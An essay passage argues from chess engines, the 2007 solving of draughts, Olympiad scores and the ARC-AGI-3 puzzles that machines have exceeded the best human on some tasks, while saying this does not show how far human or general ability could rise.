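People far more intelligent than von Neumann so far exist only in calculations such as Hsu's. Chess engines' ratings are based on games they played, and anyone can check the invariant subspace proof. Artificial systems have therefore been observed performing above the best human at particular tasks, and no study of human DNA has provided a comparable observation.

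How far performance can rise above the best human's varies with the task. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues worked out perfect play from the opening position in draughts and found that it guarantees only a draw. Tinsley could draw with the best program of 1994, so the best human may have been close to the ceiling, at least at avoiding defeat. In chess the best human was at least 676 rating points below the best possible play, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit on chess performance.

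A system with full marks at the Olympiad could be slightly or vastly better at mathematics than the seven contestants who tied with it, because the test can't measure ability beyond a perfect score. Some open problems are harder than anything on the test, but nobody has a unit for how much harder the Riemann hypothesis is than an Olympiad question.

These results show that the best human performance is not the best possible on at least some intellectual tasks, and this is the part of the argument that doesn't depend on what minds are made of. They don't show how able a human brain could become. Machines have advantages in speed, size and energy that no set of DNA variants could supply, so an engine's rating of 3558 is no evidence that a person could reach 3000.

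General ability is harder to judge. A chess engine can only play chess, whereas GPT-6 Astra can prove theorems, write software and fill in forms, so its results are better evidence of what a mind could be. But in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 say that a near-perfect score on their closed puzzles doesn't prove general intelligence. A harder test would be the kind of work that made Roe's scientists eminent, and machines have no comparable record in it. That work involves choosing a problem, running experiments and keeping going for years when most of the experiments fail.
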